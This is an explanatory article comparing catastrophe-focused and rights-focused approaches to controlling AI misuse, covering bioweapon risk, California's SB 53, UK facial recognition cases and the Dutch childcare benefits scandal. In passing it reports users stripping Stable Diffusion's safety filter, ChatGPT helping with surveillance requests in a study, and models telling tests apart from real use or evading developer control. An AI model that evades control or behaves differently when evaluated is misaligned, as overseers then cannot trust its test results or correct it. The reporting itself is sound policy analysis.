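# Catastrophe framing and rights framing in AI misuse controls

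## Two ways to decide which AI misuse to control

AI misuse controls are the rules, tests and technical restrictions that companies and governments use to try to stop people from causing harm with artificial intelligence (AI). A developer may forbid certain uses in its terms of service and train its models to refuse certain requests. A parliament may ban a practice, and a trade ministry may require a licence to export a product. These controls have to be selective, because most of what makes an AI model useful to a criminal or a secret police force also makes it useful to everyone else. A control list is the set of uses, capabilities or items that a policy, law or export regime restricts.

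People who write control lists tend to start from one of two questions. Under catastrophe framing, they ask which uses could cause mass casualties or comparably large, sudden damage. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons usually come first on their lists, followed closely by cyberattacks. Under rights framing, they ask which uses violate people's rights, above all through surveillance and discrimination. Their lists are more likely to start with facial recognition in public places or automated decisions about jobs and policing. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue that such starting points narrow the range of policies people consider. They compared one manifesto-style text from each of three camps: people who fear human extinction from AI, people who want to speed AI up, and critics of its present harms. Because it covers only one text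 per camp, the comparison is better evidence of how the arguments fit together than of how any particular law came about.

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly separates deliberate harm from malfunctions and the broader effects of widespread use, but warns that the categories overlap. Anderljung and Hazell concede that what counts as harmful is a value judgement, so the term "misuse" is unavoidably political.

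Misuse in this strict sense requires intent. A hiring program that unintentionally rejects women more often than men discriminates, but nobody has misused it. An employer who learns of the pattern and carries on comes closer to misuse. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a widely used catalogue of 777 risks from 43 earlier classifications, draws the same boundary. It lists malicious surveillance and weapons development under "malicious actors and misuse", but unfair discrimination and loss of privacy under other headings. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, still used these definitions. Misuse therefore covers nearly everything on a typical catastrophe list except loss of control over the AI itself, but only part of what rights advocates worry about.

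### An attacker and a watch list

Two hypothetical cases show where the framings differ. In one, a person acting alone asks a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for help growing and spreading a dangerous pathogen. In the other, a police contractor has a model compile a watch list of protesters using social media posts and photographs from demonstrations.

Hardly anyone would dispute that using AI to build a bioweapon is misuse. The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing and producing biological weapons, and obliges its member states to outlaw them at home. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, Michael Frank expected governments to agree fairly easily on safeguards for this reason. The harm stays invisible until the pathogen is out, and then it may be enormous. Developers can train models to refuse to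 help, and suppliers of laboratory materials can turn down orders. Evaluators can also run dangerous-capability evaluations in advance, which test whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Frank describes how RAND Corporation researchers in 2023 were comparing what language models could contribute to a bioweapon with what an ordinary internet search already turned up.

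Each of these questions is harder to answer for the watch list. The misuser might be the contractor or the police force that placed the order, though the police would deny that there was any misuse. The work may be legal where it happens and still breach the protesters' rights to privacy and assembly. Harm builds up person by person, as officers stop people on the list and others stay at home for fear of being added to it. The developer can forbid the use and close the account, but a court, a legislature or the force's own overseers have more direct power over the police. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that companies at different places in the AI supply chain differ in what they can do about misuse.

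A capability test reveals little about the watch list, since summarising posts and matching names are routine tasks the model does for other customers, but evaluators can test whether it agrees to help. For *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain and Vincent (2026) put 55 plain-language surveillance requests to ChatGPT's public website between March and May 2026 and judged every reply by hand. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33. They developed the prompts by trial against the chatbot itself and included some ordinary technical tasks, such as a facial recognition system for several cameras, so the figure is not a general rate of compliance. It does show that much of this help was available on request. Hussain and Vincent also found that broad benchmarks of harmful behaviour, such as HarmBench and AgentHarm, have no separate category for surveillance, though the newer SocialHarmBench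 includes it as one of seven. None of these tests can determine whether a police force had good grounds for its list.

| Question | Lone attacker and pathogen | Police contractor and watch list |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the misuser? | A private person | A company, the state behind it, or (on the state's view) nobody |
| Is the act lawful? | No, almost everywhere | Often unclear; it depends on the country and the mandate |
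| When does harm appear? | Suddenly, after a long invisible preparation | Gradually, from the first person listed |
| Who can stop it? | Model developer, laboratory suppliers, police | Developer in part; courts, legislators and police overseers |
| What test would detect the danger? | A dangerous-capability evaluation | A refusal test in part; otherwise a review of the actual use |

Someone who reasons from catastrophe would put using AI to make a pathogen at the top of the control list, and might well leave off using it to compile a watch list, since nobody expects a watch list to kill thousands of people in a week. Someone who reasons from rights would reverse the order. They may agree that a biological attack violates the right to life, but they rely on complaints, lawsuits and impact assessments, which work against an identifiable organisation and not against a lone attacker. They would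 also ask what happens to the innocent people whose questions about biology a company now screens and logs.

### Where a control can act

Anderljung and Hazell describe misuse as a chain in which someone acquires the means, uses them, and causes harm, and others then respond. A control can act at any link, and for AI it helps to distinguish six points where one can act.

The earliest point of control is training, when developers can remove material from the data a model learns from, as OpenAI did with violent and sexual images for its picture generator DALL-E 2. Next comes release, when the developer decides whether to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, or keep them on its own servers. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) warn that nobody can withdraw an open model once it turns out to be dangerous. Publishing the weights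 also makes safeguards easier to remove. Users of early versions of the image model Stable Diffusion could switch off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

If the developer keeps the weights, it can control access by checking who its customers are, filtering requests and closing accounts. Hussain and Vincent recount that in February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts it linked to China whose operators had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for spotting human rights demonstrations on social media. Before an organisation deploys a model on real people, a law can ban the use or require an assessment. Export controls restrict which chips, software and finished surveillance systems can cross a border. Redress comes last, and consists of punishment for the misuser and compensation or correction for the victim.

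Early controls are blunt. A developer deciding what to leave out of the training data knows nothing about the eventual user, whereas a judge knows a good deal. Anderljung and Hazell express the trade-off as a product of ratios, which amounts to the harm a control prevents for each unit of benefit it destroys:

(number of misuses ÷ number of legitimate uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use) × (chance of catching a misuse ÷ chance of catching a legitimate use by mistake) × (average effect on the misuses caught ÷ average effect on the uses caught)

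Suppose, for illustration, that one biology request in a million is malicious, but its expected harm is ten million times the value of an ordinary answer. The first two ratios then multiply to 10, so even if a filter blocks good and bad requests indiscriminately, the harm it prevents is ten times the value it destroys. Now suppose one request in a thousand to sort social media posts serves repression, and each does a hundred times as much harm as an ordinary one does good. The product is 0.1, so the same filter would destroy ten times as much value as it protected. The control then has to come later, at a point where someone can tell a police watch list from a market survey.

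Catastrophe framing therefore tends to favour controls on training, release and access, which come before an irreversible event, while rights framing tends to favour controls at deployment and redress, when the facts about the user and the victim are available. However, a rights advocate may refuse to weigh benefits against harms at all, on the ground that convenience for many does not justify persecuting a few. Early controls can also apply to things other than models. In 2021 two researchers changed a drug-discovery program to select for toxicity instead of against it, and within hours it had listed more than 40,000 candidate toxins. Anderljung and Hazell, discussing the case, thought that screening by chemical synthesis companies probably mattered even more than limits on the software.

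Export controls fit both framings. Governments have long restricted exports of chemical weapons ingredients, and when the United States limited sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, it cited surveillance and human rights abuses among the misuses that concerned it.

### AI safety and AI ethics up to 2023

The two framings have roots in two research communities. Both communities took formal shape from the mid-2010s, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), and drew on older work in the ethics of technology and the engineering of safe systems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces "AI safety" to the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who feared that a machine more intelligent than people would escape their control. "AI ethics" grew out of critical theory and the social study of science, and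 its researchers examined bias, opacity and unaccountable power in systems already in use. From 2018 they had their own conferences, AIES and FAccT. Safety researchers worried first about what an AI system might do by itself, and ethics researchers often worried about harm that no one had intended, so neither community began with misuse in the strict sense.

By 2020 people commonly described the split as one between "long-term" and "near-term" concerns. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argued that this distinction conflates four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are and how extreme they are. The cases above support their argument. A pathogen attack aided by a present-day model is extreme and uncertain but could happen soon, and a watch list compiled this year could shape a country's politics for decades.

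The two communities mostly ignored each other. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to classify 3,555 papers. It classified 95.4% as not engaging with the divide and only 32, under 1%, as attacking the other camp. Some of this lack of engagement is to be expected, since a paper on a narrow technical problem has no particular reason to mention a neighbouring field.

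The dispute became public in 2023. In March, more than a thousand researchers and technology leaders called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* replied that the harms were "real and present" and came from the people and companies deploying automated systems. (DAIR is the Distributed AI Research Institute, a critical research group, and *Stochastic Parrots* is a well-known critique of language models.) On 3 April, Data & Society's *AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023) asked for regulation in a "rights-based framework". At the end of May, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined more than 350 signatories of a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

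The British government held the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November and had to decide which risks the agenda would cover. In the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the paper that set the summit's scope, officials chose two: loss of control, and misuse, for instance in biological or cyber attacks. They referred to misuse "by non-state actors", which covers a lone attacker but not a police force that hires a contractor. They said bias and discrimination were serious but belonged in domestic policy and in existing forums such as the OECD and the Council of Europe. This scope was also diplomatically convenient. China attended, and Frank observed that a summit meant to rise above strategic rivalry could hardly turn into an argument about what rival states do with AI.

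More than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners, including trade union federations, Amnesty International and Privacy International, objected to the AI summit in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, quotes the letter's complaint that people were already "subject to authoritarian biometric surveillance, or to discredited predictive policing" while the summit focused on speculation about remote dangers. The American vice president made a similar point in London on the summit's opening day. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) spoke of AI-made bioweapons that could endanger millions, then asked whether it was not "existential" for a family when biased facial recognition put a young father in prison.

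Harris wanted both on the agenda, and most policy instruments contain both. Catastrophe framing and rights framing are ideal types, simplified models that make the difference easier to see. The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for sensitive uses and another for the most advanced models. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the European Union endorsed at the summit, affirms human rights, privacy and the reduction of bias, and also warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Its agenda for future work, however, concerns the risks from these models. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants disagreed about priorities and wanted present harms tackled with equal urgency, and the new British AI Safety Institute was to study everything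 from bias to loss of control. The concrete commitment that governments and companies made on the second day was to test the next generation of models before release.

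## The case for putting mass-casualty risk first

A promise to test models before release makes most sense if nobody can repair the harm afterwards. Supporters of catastrophe framing begin from this point and argue that a pandemic is irreversible, that no court could remedy the damage, that one person might be able to cause it, and that a few AI developers are well placed to prevent it. They conclude that legal obligations should start with those developers and a short list of dangers.

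The fullest recent statements of this case come from companies that a US federal AI law would bind. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, grants in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that some biological risks are obscure and may seem unlikely, but ranks them among the most serious because of their scale. Anthropic's proposal for a federal law, the *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026), lists four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, from the same month, has a similar list and makes addressing "the most severe risks" the primary goal of any federal framework.

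Some people who share the worry distrust the companies. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's stock market launch, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, led a public statement on the severe risks of Anthropic's work. More than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, have signed it, according to the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Amodei had called in September for developers to improve AI more slowly. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the call, according to *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026).

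### One attacker is enough

Mass killing takes both a motive and the ability to carry it out, and Amodei thinks the two seldom go together. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose. Exceptions include Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have orchestrated the anthrax attacks of 2001, and the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed at least 13 people with sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Neither used a contagious agent, which Amodei attributes to lack of ability. A model that could coach an average person through the work for weeks or months, and help whenever a step failed, would give that ability to people who already had the motive. Amodei argues that even if the motive is extremely rare, it has to arise only once for such an attack to happen.

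*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) applies the point to recklessness as well as malice. If ten research groups could each publish a dangerous model and nine decide against it, the tenth can still publish it and expose everyone to the danger. If a contagious pathogen results, there is little time to correct the mistake. The paper notes that the omicron variant of Covid-19 had infected a quarter of the US population within 100 days of its detection.

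Courts deter most harmful conduct by making the person responsible pay, but this fails when the damages exceed what that person can pay. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that judgment-proof defendants take too little care because they cannot lose more than they have. Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. If an attack killed 10 million people and all of that value went to their families, they would receive $150,000 per death. A lone attacker could pay almost nothing. When the police jail someone by mistake, a court cannot restore the lost years, but it can free the person and award damages.

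Prevention then falls largely to whoever controls the models. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the state's frontier AI law covers five to eight companies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, using public estimates of computing power, found only three models above the law's threshold in May 2026, all from xAI or OpenAI. Developers like these can screen what their models produce. Anthropic runs a classifier, a separate program that detects and blocks bioweapons content, and Amodei says it adds close to 5% to the running costs of some models. He wants a law as well as voluntary promises because he fears that competitors will skip such classifiers to save money.

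However, a developer can screen only its own models. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the largest. Gene synthesis companies can also screen orders, but Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. He supports making this screening compulsory, but as an addition to safeguards on models.

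### The arithmetic of a rare disaster

Underneath the argument is a calculation of expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. The numbers here are invented. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that someone uses AI to start a pandemic, and that the pandemic would kill 10 million people:

(1 ÷ 10,000) × 10,000,000 = 1,000 expected deaths a year

The figure of 1,000 deaths a year is an average, and in almost every year the actual number would be zero. The average is useful for comparing this danger with others. By that measure, the pandemic counts five times as much as a product fault that reliably kills 200 people a year.

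This comparison depends heavily on the probability estimate. If the estimate is 100 times too high, the expected toll falls to 10 a year and the product fault is by far the more urgent problem, but if it is 100 times too low, the expected toll rises to 100,000 a year.

| Yearly chance (invented) | Expected deaths a year | Expected lives saved a year by halving the chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 5 |
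| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 50,000 |

An error of that size is easy to make. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and equipment to create new pathogens, and they treat the danger as proportional to that number. A yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that one of these people attacks means that each has a 1 in 300 million chance of attacking each year. If AI raised their number to 3 million, and the newcomers were no more likely to attack than the experts, the yearly chance of an attack would be 1 in 100.

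Amodei expects the newcomers to be more dangerous than the experts, because they have less discipline and less to lose. He thinks the best objection to his view is that violent people may not want this weapon, since it could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at anyone in particular, and would take months of patience. He calls this "very flimsy protection to rely on", but there is almost no data to settle the matter.

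Waiting would not provide much evidence. Even if the true chance of an attack were 1 in 100 a year, there would be about a 74% chance of no attack in thirty years, so a long quiet spell would barely help anyone choose between the top and bottom rows of the table. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, but may leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

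Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests that the US government require insurers to price the most severe AI risks, as it has for years required them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. This should improve estimates of the damage, but it would probably help less with estimates of how likely each scenario is, which would still depend on someone's judgment.

A more persuasive reply is that many decisions do not need a precise probability. If a life saved is valued at $10 million, again for illustration, a control that halves the chance of the pandemic is worth $50 million a year on the lowest estimate, $5 billion on the middle one and $500 billion on the highest. A control that costs $20 million a year is worth having on all three estimates, but one that costs $50 billion a year is worth having only on the highest, so people who disagree about the probability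 will disagree about the control. The expected-loss argument is therefore much firmer for cheap, well-aimed safeguards than for very costly ones.

### Why the list should be short

Developers apply criteria beyond expected loss to keep their lists of risks short, because otherwise anyone could add a risk by imagining a large enough disaster. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company that considers a risk only if there is a plausible causal path to it and the outcome would be devastating on a large scale. The outcome must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it at that scale or cost with existing tools, and its effects must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. A police watch list of protesters would probably fail the last test, because its harm builds up gradually and a court can order the police to delete it.

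A short list is also easier to enforce. Evaluators can test whether a model helps with a pathogen, and an agency can check that a company ran the test. Nobody knows how to write a comparable test for harm to society in general. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes oversight modeled on aviation, in which qualified outsiders would examine the largest systems for Anthropic's four risks and the government could block a release on those grounds alone.

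Limiting the controls to catastrophic risk is partly a protection against the government. An official who could block a model for any harm to society could use that power against a company whose politics they disliked. One safeguard Anthropic proposes to legislators would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. The agency would need a specified violation, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding that significant catastrophic risk remained. OpenAI's blueprint would give the government even less power. It would require a federal evaluation before the most capable models are released, but leave the release decision to the developer.

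Most developers and users would notice little change. Anthropic's proposed obligations would apply only to companies that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up that builds a tutoring service on another company's model would have no new duties. Someone who asks a chatbot about tax would be unlikely to trigger the bioweapons filter, although a virologist might.

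### The threshold in California's SB 53

California has put a number on catastrophe. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from a database of AI laws, reproduces the text of the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will play a material part in "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or else in causing over $1 billion "in damage to, or loss of, property". The harm must come from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of these things:

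- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The legislature's findings do not explain the choice of 50. An earlier draft used 100, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The lower number has since spread to the New York and Illinois laws, according to CSIS, and to a proposed federal bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

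The definition covers more events than the word "catastrophic" suggests. Because serious injuries count, an AI-assisted repeat of the Tokyo subway attack would qualify. The original attack killed too few people to meet the threshold through deaths alone, but Hendrycks and colleagues put the number of seriously injured at 5,800. A cyberattack that hurts nobody could also qualify if it caused enough property damage. Since the definition concerns risk, a developer has to plan for such events before any has happened.

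An attack that injures exactly 50 people falls outside the law's definition. So do 1,000 separate incidents in one year that each kill one person, even though those certain deaths would equal the invented pandemic's expected annual deaths on the middle estimate. If an unsupervised model defrauded 100,000 people of $20,000 each, the $2 billion total would count only if a court treated the frauds as a single incident. The watch list falls well outside the definition because it involves no casualties, property damage or listed conduct. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), from the law firm Goodwin, likewise places misinformation and privacy outside the law's focus.

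The act does not cover some cases, however many people they hurt. On a plain reading, it excludes a cyberattack in which a criminal closely directs a model, because a human supervised the model. It also excludes information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, harm the model did not materially contribute to, and lawful federal government activity.

The definition determines which risks a large developer must assess and describe in a published safety framework, but crossing the threshold does not make a model illegal. A developer also has some duties far below the threshold, such as reporting a loss of control that injures even one person.

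Anthropic has used a similar number in a draft federal bill to limit when the government may step in, whereas in California it defines what companies should prepare for. According to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026), the government could order a model blocked only if at least 50 people were at risk of imminent serious harm or death, or if the model might cause $1 billion in property damage, so an imminent danger to 40 people would not be enough by itself.

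### Harm that stays below the line

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) argues that a catastrophe does not have to be one event, because smaller ethical and social harms can also accumulate until they pass a critical threshold. By contrast, the philosopher Toby Ord had described existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) treats accumulating social harms and catastrophic risks as separate categories and recommends continued assessment of both.

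Defenders of the short list can answer that slow harms belong in other laws. Amodei discusses AI surveillance as a threat to civil liberties in a separate part of *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Anthropic's framework would leave states free to legislate on matters outside the federal rules for catastrophic risk. People also have time to sue, vote and change their minds when harm is slow.

This is a good answer for harms that people can still undo, but it is less convincing for the worst kinds of surveillance. Hendrycks and colleagues include mass surveillance and censorship in their catalogue of catastrophic misuse, arguing that a regime could use them to concentrate power irreversibly. Amodei warns that AI could help someone seize power suddenly. If they are right, some surveillance is both severe and hard to reverse, and those were Anthropic's reasons for choosing its four risks. The casualty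 count and the single-incident rule keep such surveillance off a list like California's, and the best defence of those criteria is that they are easy to apply.

### Who sets the tests

SB 53 lets each large developer define its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assess its own models against them. According to CSIS, California legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to the bill in July 2025 and later removed it. New York dropped a similar requirement, while Illinois kept one. In the parallel European debate, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued that companies should not "grade their own homework". A company that chooses both the test and the pass mark can set them so that its models pass. Developers' motives may also be questioned. When Anthropic published its proposals, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics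 would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance or using frightening scenarios as marketing.

Anthropic now accepts that "self-assessment is not enough". It would require developers to engage an evaluator with no financial interest in them, who would see the unredacted risk report and publish a review. To stop companies shopping for a lenient evaluator, it suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. OpenAI proposes annual independent audits. Both companies would also exempt smaller rivals from the heaviest duties, which weakens the charge that they want to shut competitors out.

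With independent evaluation, companies would no longer assess their own models, but the list of risks would still closely resemble the one they proposed. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so even independent evaluators could miss a dangerous capability.

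## The case for putting surveillance and discrimination first

Rights framing starts from what organisations already do with AI. Police forces scan faces in the street, and welfare offices use software to choose whom to investigate for fraud. In Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives*, a group of human rights advocates write that they had seen such systems as potentially harmful since the mid-2010s, well before public debate turned to extinction. The victims are identifiable people who can testify about what happened to them. The user is usually a government or a large company, often acting within the law. The advocates describe the result as a "steady but opaque erosion of our human rights". Each new use is only a little more intrusive than the last, so there may never be a disaster that makes anyone stop.

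British plans for facial recognition in 2026 illustrate the concern about surveillance. In August, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and seven other groups, including Liberty and Big Brother Watch, asked Nottinghamshire Police to halt its planned use of live facial recognition (Collings, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police*, 2026). By early November, the Home Office was considering the technology for immigration enforcement at transport hubs (IBTimes UK, *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry*, 2026). At the end of that month, Big Brother Watch's director, Silkie Carlo, criticised the supermarket Tesco for adopting "privatised policing systems" (Big Brother Watch, *Tesco to use non-live facial recognition in over 3,000 shops*, 2026).

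### Why a larger total does not settle the matter

An expected-loss calculation adds up harms and benefits across people and favours whichever total is larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a face-scanning scheme saves each of a million commuters 10 pence a year in stolen property, but sends one innocent man to prison for a year. If an economist prices the man's year at £50,000, the scheme has a net benefit of £50,000. Someone who takes rights seriously denies that the commuters' savings can justify imprisoning him, however many commuters there are.

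Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, argue for putting surveillance and discrimination first. Writing for AlgorithmWatch, a European research and advocacy group, they hold that "violations of basic rights cannot simply be outweighed by benefits elsewhere". They also think that weighing harms and benefits numerically is less neutral than it looks, because deaths are easier to quantify than dignity. They are also concerned that the probability given for an unprecedented AI disaster comes from polling experts about their personal judgments, rather than from repeated trials, as with a coin toss.

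Critics who put surveillance and discrimination first aim much of their criticism at longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. If nearly infinite future generations count, even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs any present harm. The case for a short list of catastrophic risks does not need this premise, since ten million deaths now are reason enough to act. Those ten million people also have rights, and someone who gave no weight to numbers would have no reason to save them before saving one person. Human rights law avoids this extreme by letting the state limit many rights for the sake of the community if it can justify doing so.

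### Legality, necessity and proportionality

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life. A public authority may interfere with it only "in accordance with the law" and where "necessary in a democratic society" for one of several listed aims, such as preventing crime. Courts have built on such wording a test of legality, necessity and proportionality, which they use to decide which interferences are unacceptable, as California uses a casualty threshold to decide which risks count as catastrophic.

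Legality comes first. The authority needs a published rule, clear enough for people to foresee how it might affect them and tight enough to prevent officials from acting on a whim. Without one, the authority loses, however useful the practice is. British courts then ask four more questions, which the Supreme Court set out in a 2013 case about an Iranian bank:

- Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right?
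- Is there a rational connection between the measure and the aim?
- Could a less intrusive measure have achieved the same thing?
- Is there a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests?

In the case of the police watch list of protesters, the police could easily name an aim, preventing disorder, and show that the list served it. They would find the third question harder if a list of only the few people convicted of violence at demonstrations would work as well. They might already have failed on legality if no published rule limited whom they could add. A court could rule against them even if nobody had died or lost money, and a single person on the list could bring the case.

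### Face scanning in Cardiff and London

In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal applied this test to live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with photographs on a watch list. South Wales Police used it about 50 times between 2017 and 2019 and may have scanned about 500,000 faces, nearly all of people of no interest to the police. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had been near the cameras in a Cardiff shopping street and at a defence exhibition. The software deleted his data almost at once, and no officer spoke to him.

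Bridges won on legality because the force had no clear rules on where it could use the cameras or whom it could put on a list. One category was simply people it wanted intelligence about. The judges also found that the force's data protection impact assessment was deficient and that it had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. They issued a declaration to that effect, and the force did not appeal.

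But Bridges lost on proportionality. The judges thought that the potential benefits were great and the effect on Bridges negligible, and that the number of other people in the same position gave that effect no more weight. "It is not a question of simple multiplication," they wrote. This is awkward for rights framing, because the refusal to add up small benefits that protects the man in prison would, if applied to small intrusions, leave little of the complaint about accumulation. However, the judges suggested that it may be right to weigh the effect on everyone in a challenge to a general policy or a statute.

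Shaun Thompson, a Black volunteer who works with young people at risk of violence, and Silkie Carlo brought the next major challenge. In February 2024, a Metropolitan Police system near London Bridge matched Thompson to his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail after allegedly injuring Thompson. Officers doubted the match but questioned him anyway, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Carlo told the court she had stayed away from a republican demonstration at the King's coronation because the police had announced they would scan faces there.

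The Metropolitan Police replaced its policy that September and later agreed to pay Thompson a settlement. The claimants then challenged the new policy. In April 2026 the judges in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) dismissed the claim, finding that the policy's limits were enough to make it lawful. The policy allows scanning only in crime or missing-person hotspots, in certain security operations, or where specific intelligence places a wanted person at a location. It also sets out who may go on each list.

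By then the scale had grown. A statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, counted 130 deployments in the eight months to May 2025, in which the police scanned 1,707,194 people. The watch lists averaged 15,537 names, whereas the South Wales lists had held between 400 and 800. The claimants did not argue that this was disproportionate, so the court did not decide whether it was. The judges also declined to consider what might follow from permanent cameras, such as those recently installed in part of Croydon, because that would be speculation. Evaluators who test frontier models, by contrast, are employed to speculate about what might happen. In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, Page (2026) regards the questions left open by the narrow challenge as significant. Starkey (2026) says in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial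 use of facial recognition* that an appeal is likely.

The government wants to keep the technology and regulate it. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credits the Croydon cameras with 173 arrests in about six months and reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year. It gives no figure for a comparable area without cameras, so the fall may have had other causes. The planned law would restrict scanning to places where officers believe wanted people could be present. Bridges' lawyers proposed a similar restriction years earlier, but the courts did not think it necessary.

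### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2004 and 2019 the Dutch tax office stopped parents' childcare benefits and ordered them to repay all they had received, sometimes over tiny mistakes. The office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Marriages broke up and people lost their homes. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents, though it is unclear from that number alone how many removals the debts caused.

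The Dutch data protection authority found that the tax office had discriminated through its use of nationality. Officials processed information about applicants' dual nationality when assessing claims and looking for organised fraud, and the office's risk system used it to classify people automatically. The law firm Clifford Chance's *Dutch government fraud scandal leads to record breaking GDPR fine* (2022) describes this system as a self-learning algorithm. According to Enforcement Tracker, a database of data protection fines, the office did not need the information for any of these purposes and should have deleted it in January 2014. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reported that the office still held it for over 1.4 million people in May 2018.

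The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. That November, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) fined the finance minister €2.75 million (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). It imposed a second fine, of €3.7 million, for a fraud blacklist of 270,000 people (AP, *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list*, 2022). The second fine came out of public money and amounted to less than €14 for each person on the list.

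The algorithm was only one cause. According to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024), a parliamentary inquiry found that the benefits law let officials reclaim an entire allowance because of a typing error in a child's date of birth. In the Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*, the committee's chair, Michiel van Nispen, blames all three branches of government and says that people were denied justice "even in court". The scandal is therefore strong evidence that automated selection can discriminate on a national scale, but weaker evidence that AI caused the ruin that followed. It is also doubtful that the scandal involved misuse in the strict sense, since the officials were trying to catch fraud. The authority could fine the ministry without proving that anyone meant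 harm.

### Controls on the organisation that uses the system

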